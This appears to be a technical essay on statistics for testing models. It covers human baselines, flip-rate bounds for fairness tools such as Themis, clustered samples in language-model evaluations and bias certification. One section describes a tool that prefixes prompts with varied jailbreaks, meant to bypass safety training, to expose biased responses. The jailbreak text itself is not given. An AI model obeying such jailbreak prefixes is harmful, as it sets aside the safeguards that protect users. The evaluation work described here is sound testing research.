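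The other example, RLATAugMixNoJSD, ranks second of seven networks on reported accuracy under JPEG compression, at 96.6%, but last on the share of labels kept, at 93.7%. Both figures cover the same range of edits. With two labels and 99.4% accuracy on the originals, they should differ by at most 0.6 points, apart from sampling error. Another network, RLAT, shows the opposite mismatch, with 94.4% accuracy and 97.7% of labels kept, so a swap of the two networks' figures would explain most of the discrepancy.

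The case for checking predictions is stronger when there are more labels and more mistakes. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 16 categories in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* and found pairs of networks in which the one that was more accurate under noise was less consistent.

### How far to trust the human baseline

Hu and colleagues treat human performance as unaffected until the data prove a drop, but they treat a network's performance as affected until the data prove a gain.

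The tolerated range therefore depends partly on how many human judgements the researchers could afford to collect, and fewer judgements make a harder test for the network. Suppose that people's true accuracy falls from 95% on the originals to 90% in some band of visual change. With 250 judgements in that band, a binomial test at the 5% level detects the drop about 92% of the time. With 50 judgements it does so only about 38% of the time, and when the drop goes undetected, the tolerated range extends into images that people find harder. With enough judgements, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant and the range shrinks.

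The European Medicines Agency warns of a related problem in drug trials, where an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. That error favours the new drug, whereas the error here counts against the network. A margin for people would remove the asymmetry. The range would end where the data no longer show that human accuracy has dropped by less than, say, one point, so fewer participants would give a narrower range.

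Hu and colleagues checked whether their limits are stable. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the confidence intervals of the subsets' human performance curves overlapped with those of the curve for the full data. But overlap only means that they found no difference, and the subsets were drawn from the same data they were compared against.

Participants used their own screens, which is a weakness in a study of brightness and contrast. *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark of how camera settings affect vision models, tested 43 people in a blacked-out room because online platforms can't control lighting, screen calibration or timing. A 200-millisecond glimpse is a fair match for a network that processes an image in one pass, but drivers can look for longer.

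Shen and colleagues dropped the significance cut-off in their follow-up. They collected about 70,000 judgements of degraded images from 7,718 people and drew curves of accuracy against visual change, from no change to total loss, for people and for 21 networks. Their main index is

1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve).

A standard ResNet50 scored 0.64 under median blur, and 0.83 after retraining on degraded images. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, although the best three did better than people under the heaviest Gaussian noise. More participants now make the human curve more precise without moving a cut-off. But a network scores 1 only if its curve never falls below the human one. A network exactly as accurate as people would usually score less than 1, because random error would push its estimated curve below theirs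 somewhere. Using 1 as the pass mark would therefore bring back the zero-margin problem.

People also no longer reliably recognise degraded images better than networks do. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people viewed images with six types of artificial distortion, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes, for 2.5 seconds each. The best networks matched or beat the best human observers. For distortions like these, a network could meet a requirement based on human performance and still fail on many images that it is able to recognise.

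Matching human performance does not make a system safe. *SynDORBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models in poor visibility, takes 80% accuracy as its threshold for operational use, citing research on how well people detect others in the real world. At that threshold, one answer in five can be wrong. Railway standards express human performance in a form more useful for a safety argument. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes the human error probability, the rate at which an operator gets a task wrong, as an established measure. This rate can be compared with a hazard target, unlike a limit on visual change, which does not account for how often drivers meet heavy frost or what happens when they miss a car.

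Later work on these requirements has loosened their wording more than the rule itself. *Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement that extends them to detecting and outlining objects, keeps the inequality with no margin. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), which adds reliability to an established method for building safety arguments, requires performance to remain "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light. *Suitability Filter* (2025), from outside this line of work, does use a numerical margin for the permitted loss, which the user has to choose. It estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data and runs a non-inferiority test against its accuracy on the original test set.

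## Loan decisions: how many samples support a stated flip rate

Loan-decision software answers yes or no, so the tolerance is a flip rate rather than an angle. For example, race may change the decision for at most 1% of applicants. The tester must work out how many applicants to try before a low count of flips is good evidence of a low flip rate. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced an early tool for this, Themis, but its stopping rule has a flaw.

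### What Themis counts

Themis needs the decision program and a list of the attributes it takes as input, with their possible values. It measures what Galhotra and colleagues call the causal discrimination score:

score = (number of inputs whose decision changes for at least one other value of the tested attribute) / (number of possible inputs).

Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, a paper on a later version of the tool, demonstrate it on a small loan program with these rules:

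| Applicant's income | Green or orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | denied | approved |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | approved | denied |
| Above $100,000 | approved | approved |

Race matters in two of the three income brackets, so the exact score is 66.7% if the brackets are equally likely. Themis measured 66.9%. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, because every race gets a loan in two brackets out of three. Galhotra and colleagues found a milder case in a decision tree that predicts income from census data and was designed to ignore gender. The rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the gender flipped 11.27% of the decisions.

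An input counts if *any* other value flips the decision, so the score can be higher than the flip rate for a single swap. Suppose the loan program's races are green, orange, blue and purple. For a green applicant on $40,000, changing race to blue or purple flips the decision, but changing it to orange does not. Swapping each applicant's race for a random different one would flip 44% of decisions, compared with a score of 67%. Galhotra and colleagues prove that testing more attributes together never lowers the score. One of their census classifiers scored 0.05% for race alone and 98.1% for race and country together. Country has dozens of values, and a change to any of them could flip the decision.

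In the calculations below, one sample is one applicant and all the variants tried, and it either flips or doesn't. Counting each variant as a separate sample would exaggerate the evidence, because results for the same applicant are correlated.

### A stopping rule that fails on clean results

Themis doesn't fix the number of samples in advance. It works as follows:

1. Draw an applicant at random, with every value of every attribute equally likely.
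2. Run the program on the applicant and on copies with other values of the tested attribute, until the decision flips or the values run out.
3. Update p, the share of applicants so far whose decision flipped.
4. After a minimum number of samples, compute the error z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of samples and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Stop if the error is below the bound that the user chose. Otherwise draw another applicant, up to a set maximum.

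The error is half the width of the standard textbook (Wald) interval, which assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve around the true rate. With an error bound of one percentage point, Themis would stop after about 3,460 samples if the observed rate were 10%, and after about 380 if it were 1%.

If there are no flips, p and the computed error are both 0, however few samples there are. Themis then stops as soon as it passes the minimum number of samples and reports a rate of 0 with an error of 0. Suppose the minimum is 100. A program that flips on 1% of applicants has a 37% chance of producing no flips in 100 samples, and one that flips on 3% still has a chance of nearly 5%. The exact 95% upper confidence bound after 100 samples with no flips is therefore about 3%.

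The Wald interval is also unreliable when there are only a few flips. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars of this kind are usually far too narrow on small tests of language models.

Galhotra and colleagues print six causal scores as "<0.01%" and conclude that Themis can verify that many programs do not discriminate by race or gender. A bound of 0.01% would take almost 30,000 samples with no flips, and the stopping rule doesn't ensure that Themis draws that many. Their other results are also not precise to the two decimal places printed. They prove that the difference in approval rates between groups can never exceed the causal score, but in seven of their published comparisons it does, probably because of sampling error. The largest excess is 1.7 points (8.9% against 7.2%).

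### How many clean samples a limit requires

The right number follows from a short calculation. If the true flip rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most α = 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

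n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a flip rate limit of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean samples. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. For small limits, n is close to 3/p, so 100 clean samples support a limit of about 3%.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the limit on the flip rate. At a limit of 1%, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99999999% increases the number of samples from 299 to 2,292, which is less than eight times as many. Cutting the limit to a tenth at the same confidence takes about ten times as many.

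### Allowing a few flips

A plan that allows no flips will fail many good programs. If the limit is 1% and a program's true flip rate is only 0.1%, a test of 299 samples still has a 26% chance of finding at least one flip. A tester can reduce this risk by planning a larger sample and accepting a small number of flips.

The exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k flips in n samples, the upper bound is the rate p* at which k or fewer flips would have a probability of exactly α:

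Σ C(n, i) (p*)ⁱ (1 − p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n samples flip. When k = 0, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the zero-flip formula. For other values of k, a computer finds p* by trial and error. The table gives the smallest sample sizes that bring the bound down to each limit at 95% confidence. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder method.

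| Limit on the flip rate | Exact, no flips | Exact, one flip | Exact, two flips | Hoeffding, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | about 150 million |

Allowing flips helps good programs pass the test without making it easier for bad ones. A program with a true flip rate of 0.1% passes the 1% limit 74% of the time with 299 samples, 92% with 473 and 97% with 628. Programs closer to the limit need far more samples. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chances of passing are 22%, 32% and 39%, and reaching 80% takes about 1,940 samples, with up to 12 flips allowed.

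*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the Clopper-Pearson method because its lower bound for rare events is often zero, which gives no information about how common the event is. That is a problem when trying to prove that a model is harmful, but a tester who wants to show that a flip rate is low needs only the upper bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that can be worked out by hand:

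upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

After 100 samples with no flips, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 12.2% on the flip rate, compared with 3.0% for the exact method. The inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must cover the widest possible spread, which for yes/no results occurs at a rate of 50%. Rare flips vary much less. The margin it adds to the observed rate also shrinks with the square root of n, so halving that margin takes four times as many samples, whereas the exact bound for a sample with no flips roughly halves when n doubles. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for the average size of a change in score, where the binomial formula doesn't apply.

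### Stopping when the results look good

These sample sizes are valid only if the tester fixes the number of samples and the allowed flips in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 samples, sees one flip, extends the test to 473, sees a second flip, and extends it again to 628. Each of the three plans alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a program with a true flip rate of 1%, but this tester has a 9.3% chance of passing it because success under any of the three is enough. With no limit on extensions, the program would be certain to pass eventually.

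Khosravi and Huo measured the same effect on leaderboards of AI models in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026). They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51% of runs. A tester who stops when the results look decisive tends to stop when they look that way by chance.

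Themis has this flaw too. Its computed error is smaller when the observed rate happens to be low, so it tends to stop sampling when it has underestimated the rate.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously, whatever the sample size. With 95% confidence, every interval contains the true rate, so the tester can check the results after each sample and stop at any time.

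The simplest construction divides the permitted error among the looks. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, look number n gets an error allowance of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

where δ is the total allowance, such as 0.05. The allowances add up to δ even if the looks never end. Each interval then comes from Hoeffding's inequality with δₙ in place of δ. This is easy to program but expensive: it takes about 139,000 clean samples to establish a flip rate below 1%.

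Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, use a tighter formula in their tool VeriFair. The tool keeps sampling until the interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, then returns a pass or a fail. They checked a neural network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. Their tests compared how often different groups get a favourable result, but the formula works for any yes/no rate. Showing a flip rate below 1% at 95% confidence would take about 63,000 samples with no flips. VeriFair may never stop if the true rate is exactly at the limit.

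### A cheaper test by betting

Both formulas need large samples because, like Hoeffding's inequality, they allow for as much spread as a flip rate of 50% would produce. Khosravi and Huo instead measure evidence by the capital of an imaginary gambler. Their method can be adapted to flip rates and then needs much smaller samples.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each sample, the gambler bets half of the capital that the decision will not flip, at odds that would be fair if the flip rate were 1%. A clean sample multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5/99, or about 1.005, and a flip halves it. If the true rate is 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every sample and pass the program as soon as the capital reaches 20.

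Reaching 20 takes 595 samples with no flips, 734 with one and 872 with two, compared with 299, 473 and 628 for the fixed plans. The sample is larger, but the tester can keep going after an unlucky flip without weakening the guarantee. Testing a program with a true flip rate of 0.1% would take about 690 samples on average. A gambler who bet everything each time would reach 20 after 299 clean samples, as in the fixed plan, but would have nothing left to bet after the first flip.

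*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies the method in the opposite direction, to test for a difference. Its gambler bets that a system treats two groups differently, and the auditor rejects the system as unfair once the gambler's capital passes 1/α. To support a pass, the gambler has to bet that the flip rate is below the limit.

### Which applicants the sample has to represent

A bound on the flip rate applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. Themis makes every combination of values equally likely, but a bank's applicants are not spread evenly across those combinations. In the example program, race affects the decision for 67% of applicants under Themis's sampling. That would fall to 20% if 80% of the bank's applicants earned more than $100,000.

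Uniform sampling can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a program flips only for one type of applicant, who makes up 0.1% of the possible inputs but 30% of the bank's customers. A uniform sample of 299 inputs will miss this type 74% of the time. The tester would then report a flip rate below 1%, although the rate among customers is 30%.

To support a claim about the flip rate in use, the tester has to draw the original inputs from the operational distribution, for example by picking past applications at random. The changed copies need not be typical, because they are used to check what would have happened to the same person with a different value of the attribute.

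Themis can run on a set of realistic inputs, but it doesn't compute a confidence level in that mode. Galhotra and colleagues explain that the result is only as strong as the developers' confidence that the inputs are representative. This warning is fair, but it combines two uncertainties. If the tester draws past applications at random, the exact bound still accounts for sampling error, but the tester has to separately assess the risk that next year's applicants will differ from last year's.

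Other tools state the distribution as part of the claim, so a reader can see which inputs the guarantee covers and dispute the choice. VeriFair, by Bastani and colleagues, requires a population model, a small program that generates random people. In their hiring example, half the candidates are men, and the men average 15 years of experience and the women 10. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024) adds random prefixes to sets of prompts and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the probability of an unbiased response.

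### Why a search cannot bound the rate

Many later tools search for discriminatory inputs instead of sampling at random. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the aim as finding as many such inputs as possible. A typical tool takes a pair of inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute, changes their other attributes, and uses a score to guide the search towards pairs that get different decisions. One such pair proves that the attribute can affect the decision. How many such pairs the tool finds depends on how common they are and how well it searches.

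Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, provide a direct check using models made of 50 small decision trees. Such a model divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same decision. Their method compares boxes to calculate the exact share of inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision. They also gave several testing tools an hour each on the same models. The table shows how many discriminatory inputs Themis and two search tools, AFT and ExpGA, found.

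| What the model predicts, and the attribute | Exact share that flips | AFT | ExpGA | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 12 |
| Credit risk, gender | 2.19% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 |
| Passing the bar exam, race | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 75 |
| Reoffending, race | 2.85% | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 |
| Response to bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 |

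(The paper's table of counts labels the attribute in the bar exam and reoffending rows as age, but the running times match its earlier results for race.)

ExpGA found 176 times as many cases in the bar exam model as in the reoffending model, although the true share of inputs that flip is about 32 times smaller in the bar exam model. AFT found none in the bar exam model, where about one possible input in 1,100 flips. A random sample of about 3,300 inputs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that flips. A failed search therefore puts no upper limit on the flip rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach the inputs that flip. Themis samples at random, but its counts in the table can't be turned into rates without the number of inputs it tried.

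Exact calculation can prove that a flip rate is zero, which no sample can. Zhao and colleagues' method took under a tenth of a second to prove that race and gender never change the decisions of a model that predicts income. If the calculated share of inputs whose decision flips is exactly zero, the flip rate is zero for any mix of applicants. A nonzero share counts every possible input equally, so it does not give the flip rate among real applicants. The method also becomes much slower as the number of trees in the model grows.

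Search is most useful for finding faults to repair. In an example from *Fairness Invariants* (2026), a rule that screens a decision program's inputs eliminated all 206 known discriminatory cases. To estimate how often the repaired program still flips, the tester needs a new random sample from the operational distribution. Supporting an upper limit of 1% on the flip rate requires at least 299 cases with no flips.

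## One quantity written in several forms: what counts as an independent sample

The 299 clean samples that support a 1% limit on the flip rate must be independent. Tests of language models often break this condition, because rewriting a question takes much less work than finding a new one. Someone who writes 20 versions of each of 100 questions collects 2,000 outputs, but these aren't independent, because a model that fails on one version of a question will probably fail on others.

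In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested whether language models give the same answer when a quantity changes form. A program generated 3,600 arithmetic word problems from six templates, each with an exact answer, and rewrote their numbers in five ways: as fractions (0.5 to 1/2), in scientific notation (8230 to 8.23 × 10³), as percentages, as words, and in smaller units (2 m to 200 cm). Each of the five families of rewrites has 1,000 pairs.

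Every base problem appears in two to four forms, and the main score counts it as correct only if the model gets all of them right. Each base problem therefore counts as one sample, however many forms it has.

| Model | Correct in the original form | Correct in every form | Gap in points (95% interval) | Family with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) | units, 2.6 points |
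| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.6) | fractions, 7.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit copy | 99.5% | 94.2% | 5.3 (4.5 to 6.0) | scientific notation, 9.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit copy | 99.5% | 93.5% | 6.0 (5.2 to 6.8) | scientific notation, 11.3 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 12.1 (11.0 to 13.2) | units, 28.1 points |

Atta-Duncan treats three percentage points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, and calls this threshold pragmatic. It does not come from a power calculation. Seven of the 25 combinations of model and family show a statistically significant loss above three points.

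Not all of the other 18 have passed an equivalence test with a three-point margin. GPT-OSS lost 2.6 points on units, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.7, so its true loss could exceed the margin. Its gap across all forms is at most 1.9 points, which is within the margin.

### When the scoring program causes the flips

Each prompt asked for a last line containing a number and a unit, and a short program read that line. The program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, and the prompts didn't include this restriction. After Atta-Duncan converted the rejected format into the accepted one, GPT-OSS's score on the problems in scientific notation rose from 1.7% to 98.8%, and Mistral's rose from 0.5% to 99.6%. The table above uses the corrected scores.

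The uncorrected scores produced p-values below 10⁻²⁹⁷. A significance test can't distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the scoring, so a tester has to read some of the failed answers.

A second problem was that a limit on answer length cut off 85 answers in scientific notation from the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-9B and 110 from the 8-bit copy. Of the answers that finished, 98.6% and 99.6% respectively were correct, so most of the loss in that family comes from the limit. Nobody knows how many of the unfinished answers would have been correct.

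Mistral does make unit errors. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. For example, when asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it gave 3,630 instead of 36.3.

### McNemar's test detects a net shift

To test each family, Atta-Duncan used the exact version of McNemar's test, which sorts the pairs into four cells. These are Mistral's results on the 1,000 problems with a percentage form:

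| | Percentage form right | Percentage form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original form right | 872 | 44 |
| Original form wrong | 42 | 42 |

The test starts from the assumption that both forms have the same overall success rate, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. It ignores the 914 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. If the assumption holds, each of the remaining pairs is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. With b changes one way and c the other,

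p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed over i = 0, 1, …, min(b, c),

and p = 1 if b and c are equal. For 44 and 42, p is 0.91, or 1.00 after Holm's correction for testing five families.

Writing the number as a percentage made no difference to Mistral by this test, but 86 of the 1,000 pairs changed between right and wrong, a flip rate of 8.6% with an exact 95% upper confidence bound of about 10.2%. The share of pairs with different answers is probably higher, because both answers were wrong in another 42 pairs, and two wrong answers can differ.

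The 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-9B changed on only 28 pairs in the same family, a third as many as Mistral. Of those, 21 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, so its result is significant (corrected p = 0.038), unlike Mistral's.

McNemar's test is useful for someone who is choosing which form to put in a prompt and cares about net accuracy. The net shift gives only a lower bound on the flip rate, since |b − c| can't exceed b + c, where b and c are the numbers of items answered correctly in only the first form and only the second.

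The exact version also has low power in small samples. Fagerland and colleagues found that its false alarm rate barely exceeds 3% even with 100 pairs, although the nominal rate is 5%. They recommend a variant called mid-p. In one of their medical examples, with 7 changes in one direction and 1 in the other, the exact test gives p = 0.070 and mid-p gives p = 0.039.

The percentage sign may not have caused all 86 of Mistral's flips. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts unchanged, Mistral gave a different answer to one of them. One in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the rate of flips from noise alone is essentially unknown. The 86 flips also split almost evenly between the two directions, as they would if noise had caused them. Running the original 1,000 prompts twice would show how often answers flip when the prompt doesn't change.

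### Why 20 variants are not 20 samples

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar results from the same input tend to be, compared with results from different inputs. If the flip rate is 2% and ρ = 0.5, the chance that a variant flips rises from 2% to 51% when another variant of the same input is known to have flipped.

If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results from one input has variance mσ² from the results themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. The average of all n results then has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent results. Setting the two equal gives

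effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The divisor is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to plan trials that assign whole seminar groups instead of individual students.

For 100 inputs with 20 variants each and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 2,000 outputs carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. Adding more variants per input would raise this effective sample size only toward a limit of 100/0.5 = 200. Spreading the same 2,000 outputs over more inputs would raise it much further.

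| Inputs | Variants of each | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,818 | 1,333 |
| 400 | 5 | 1,429 | 667 |
| 100 | 20 | 690 | 190 |

Correlations near 0.5 do occur in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without clustering for models made by Anthropic. MGSM has 250 school mathematics questions, each in several languages, for 2,500 items. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which means the 2,500 answers give about as much information as 700 independent ones and implies a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05 and the implied correlation is a little above 0.5. These figures are based on whether answers were right or wrong, and the correlation between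 flips could be different.

A tester doesn't need to know ρ to compute an interval, provided that some flips occur. Atta-Duncan drew base problems at random with replacement, kept all the forms of each problem together, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in the same way because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, describes all its routines as decades old and attributes their limited use to a lack of convenient tools.

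### What a clean result supports

If the 2,000 outputs contain no flips, a tester who treats them as independent will report a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.15%. With an effective sample size of 190, the bound is about 1.6%, or about ten times as high.

Even the 1.6% rests on an assumption that can't be checked from the data. When nothing flips, the results don't vary, so ρ can't be estimated. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample of a set with no flips also has no flips, and the resulting interval has zero width. In a side experiment with 120 base problems, nine of Atta-Duncan's ten comparisons between two ways of spotting wrong answers produced the interval [0, 0]. Atta-Duncan rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that the two methods are equivalent.

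The safe approach is to count inputs. If none of the 100 inputs flipped on any of its 20 variants, then with 95% confidence at most 3.0% of inputs would flip on at least one of 20 such variants. The average flip rate can't be higher than that share, so 3.0% bounds it too, whatever the correlation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit in medical surveys, where the effective sample size approaches the number of practices when patients within a practice are highly alike. The extra variants still make the test stricter, because they give a fragile input more chances to flip. But a 1% limit that holds for any correlation still takes 299 inputs with no flips.

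The right unit also depends on how broad the claim is. Three of Atta-Duncan's models answered all 1,000 pairs in the number-word family correctly, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on their flip rate. All those problems come from one template in which only the number words change, from two to twelve. The bound holds for new problems from that template, but it doesn't extend to number words in general.

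Mistral's accuracy on units was 98%, 94%, 61% and 44% in the four templates. For a claim about unit conversion in general, the templates are the clusters, and by the formula the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 15 independent problems. That estimate is very uncertain because there are only four templates.

### Certifying whole sets of prompts

A tester can also build the right unit into the test from the start. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* does this with a tool called LLMCert-B, or QuaCer-B in an earlier version. One of its tests begins with two prompts that ask a model to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. The tool then works as follows:

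1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
2. Collect the model's two responses.
3. Run a bias detector, which marks the pair of responses as biased or unbiased.
4. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased pair.

Each sample is a whole set of prompts with its prefix, so the two responses never count as separate samples. The prefixes are either strings of 100 random tokens or variations on jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training.

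The researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 250 such gender pairs. With mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval for the probability of an unbiased pair was 22 to 42% for Mistral-7B, 44 to 67% for GPT-3.5, 80 to 96% for GPT-4 and 92 to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 was unbiased on 99.8% of pairs without a prefix and on 99.9% with the original jailbreak, so sampling varied jailbreaks revealed failures that the fixed prompts had missed.

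Fifty samples give wide intervals. A model that shows no bias in any of the 50 gets an interval of 93 to 100%, so even the best certificate allows for bias in up to 7% of cases. A model that shows bias in 25 gets 36 to 64%. The paper justifies using 50 samples by reporting that more samples changed the bounds only slightly, but raising the lower end to 99% would take 368 samples, all without bias (a one-sided bound would take 299). Averaging 250 intervals doesn't make them narrower. The average describes a typical certificate and is not itself a 95% interval.

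*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests. The language draws each prompt independently because the confidence intervals would otherwise be invalid. Its version of the gender test uses 1,000 sampled sets, and if every set passed, the interval would be 99.6 to 100%.

They also certified two models that answer questions about simulated driving scenes, stating that they used 200 samples per test. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL correctly said yes in 83.2% of scenes in clear weather (interval 78 to 88%) and 6.0% in hard rain (3 to 10%). No count out of 200 gives 83.2%, but 208 out of 250 does, and it also fits the reported interval. The scenes were not paired, so the flip rate is unknown, but the difference between the two rates implies that rain would change at least about 77% of the answers.

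Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, but the model in their example is overly cautious, advising against a safe turn because visibility is poor. In the braking test, rain made both models more accurate.

The score for a whole set depends on how many versions the set contains, as Themis's score for loan software does. In LLMCert-B's race test, the detector reports bias if the model agrees with a stereotype about some groups but not all. Adding a third group lowered Mistral-7B's interval for one kind of prefix from 46–73% to 20–46%. The researchers partly attribute this to the detector, since three answers can differ in more ways than two. Atta-Duncan's score also depends on the number of versions.

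### Errors in the bias detector

A certificate of this kind covers one distribution of prompts and one detector. It doesn't give the rate of biased responses for ordinary users, because their questions don't begin with random jailbreaks. Refusals also count as unbiased, and several models, including GPT-4 in the race test, often refused to answer.

The detector for the gender test agreed with the majority verdict of three human judges on 76% of 490 pairs of responses. When it reported bias, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only half of the biased pairs. These figures imply that it also flags about 3% of unbiased pairs.

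Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the formula for correcting such errors:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true share,

where TPR is the share of biased cases that the detector flags and FPR is the share of unbiased cases that it flags. GPT-4's interval of 80 to 96% unbiased means that the detector flagged 4 to 20% of pairs. With TPR = 0.50 and FPR = 0.03, the true share of biased pairs could be anywhere from 2 to 36%.

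Low limits are much harder to certify with such a detector. It would flag 3.0% of pairs from an unbiased model and 3.5% from a model that is biased 1% of the time. Telling the two models apart with 80% power would take about 9,000 sets, even if the tester knew the detector's error rates exactly.

The tester has to estimate those rates from human labels, and the test by Feng and colleagues allows for the uncertainty in these estimates. With 490 labelled pairs, the allowance is about 1.7 percentage points, more than three times the half-point difference the test has to detect. An unbiased model would usually fail, however many responses the tester collected, unless the tester also obtained more human labels or a better detector.

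## Two wordings of one question: comparing whole output distributions

When a language model samples its output, a tester can ask it each wording of a question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. This works for one question at a time, because totals over many questions can be equal even when the answers to individual questions change with the wording.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" 168,700 times, and it answered yes 87.0% of the time. When they wrote "R.A. Fisher" and repeated the question as many times, it answered yes 94.8% of the time. The paper's introduction presents the dots as the only change, but the caption under these figures gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not account for the whole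 gap.

### Why a large enough sample always finds a difference

The usual difference test for two yes-rates, with n answers each, computes

z = |p̂₁ − p̂₂| / √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n)

and calls the difference significant if z exceeds 1.96. As n grows, the numerator settles at the true gap and the denominator shrinks towards zero, so z grows without limit unless the true rates are exactly equal. About 210 answers per wording would give 80% power to detect the gap in the Fisher example. With 168,700 answers, z is about 80, and the test could also detect a gap of 0.3 percentage points.

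A network calculates its probabilities from the exact text of the prompt, so two wordings will almost never have identical yes-rates. The test's assumption that the rates are equal is therefore almost certainly false, and its result depends largely on how many answers the tester collects.

### Harmless rewordings as a yardstick

Acharyya and colleagues ask instead whether the new wording changes the yes-rate more than harmless rewordings do. The tester first lists the rewordings that should make no difference. Their list combines a title ("Prof.", "Professor" or none), several forms of Fisher's name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". The test then runs as follows:

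1. Draw m rewordings at random from the list.
2. Ask the model each one r times and estimate its yes-rate, p̂ⱼ.
3. Ask the tested wording r times and estimate its yes-rate, p̂′.
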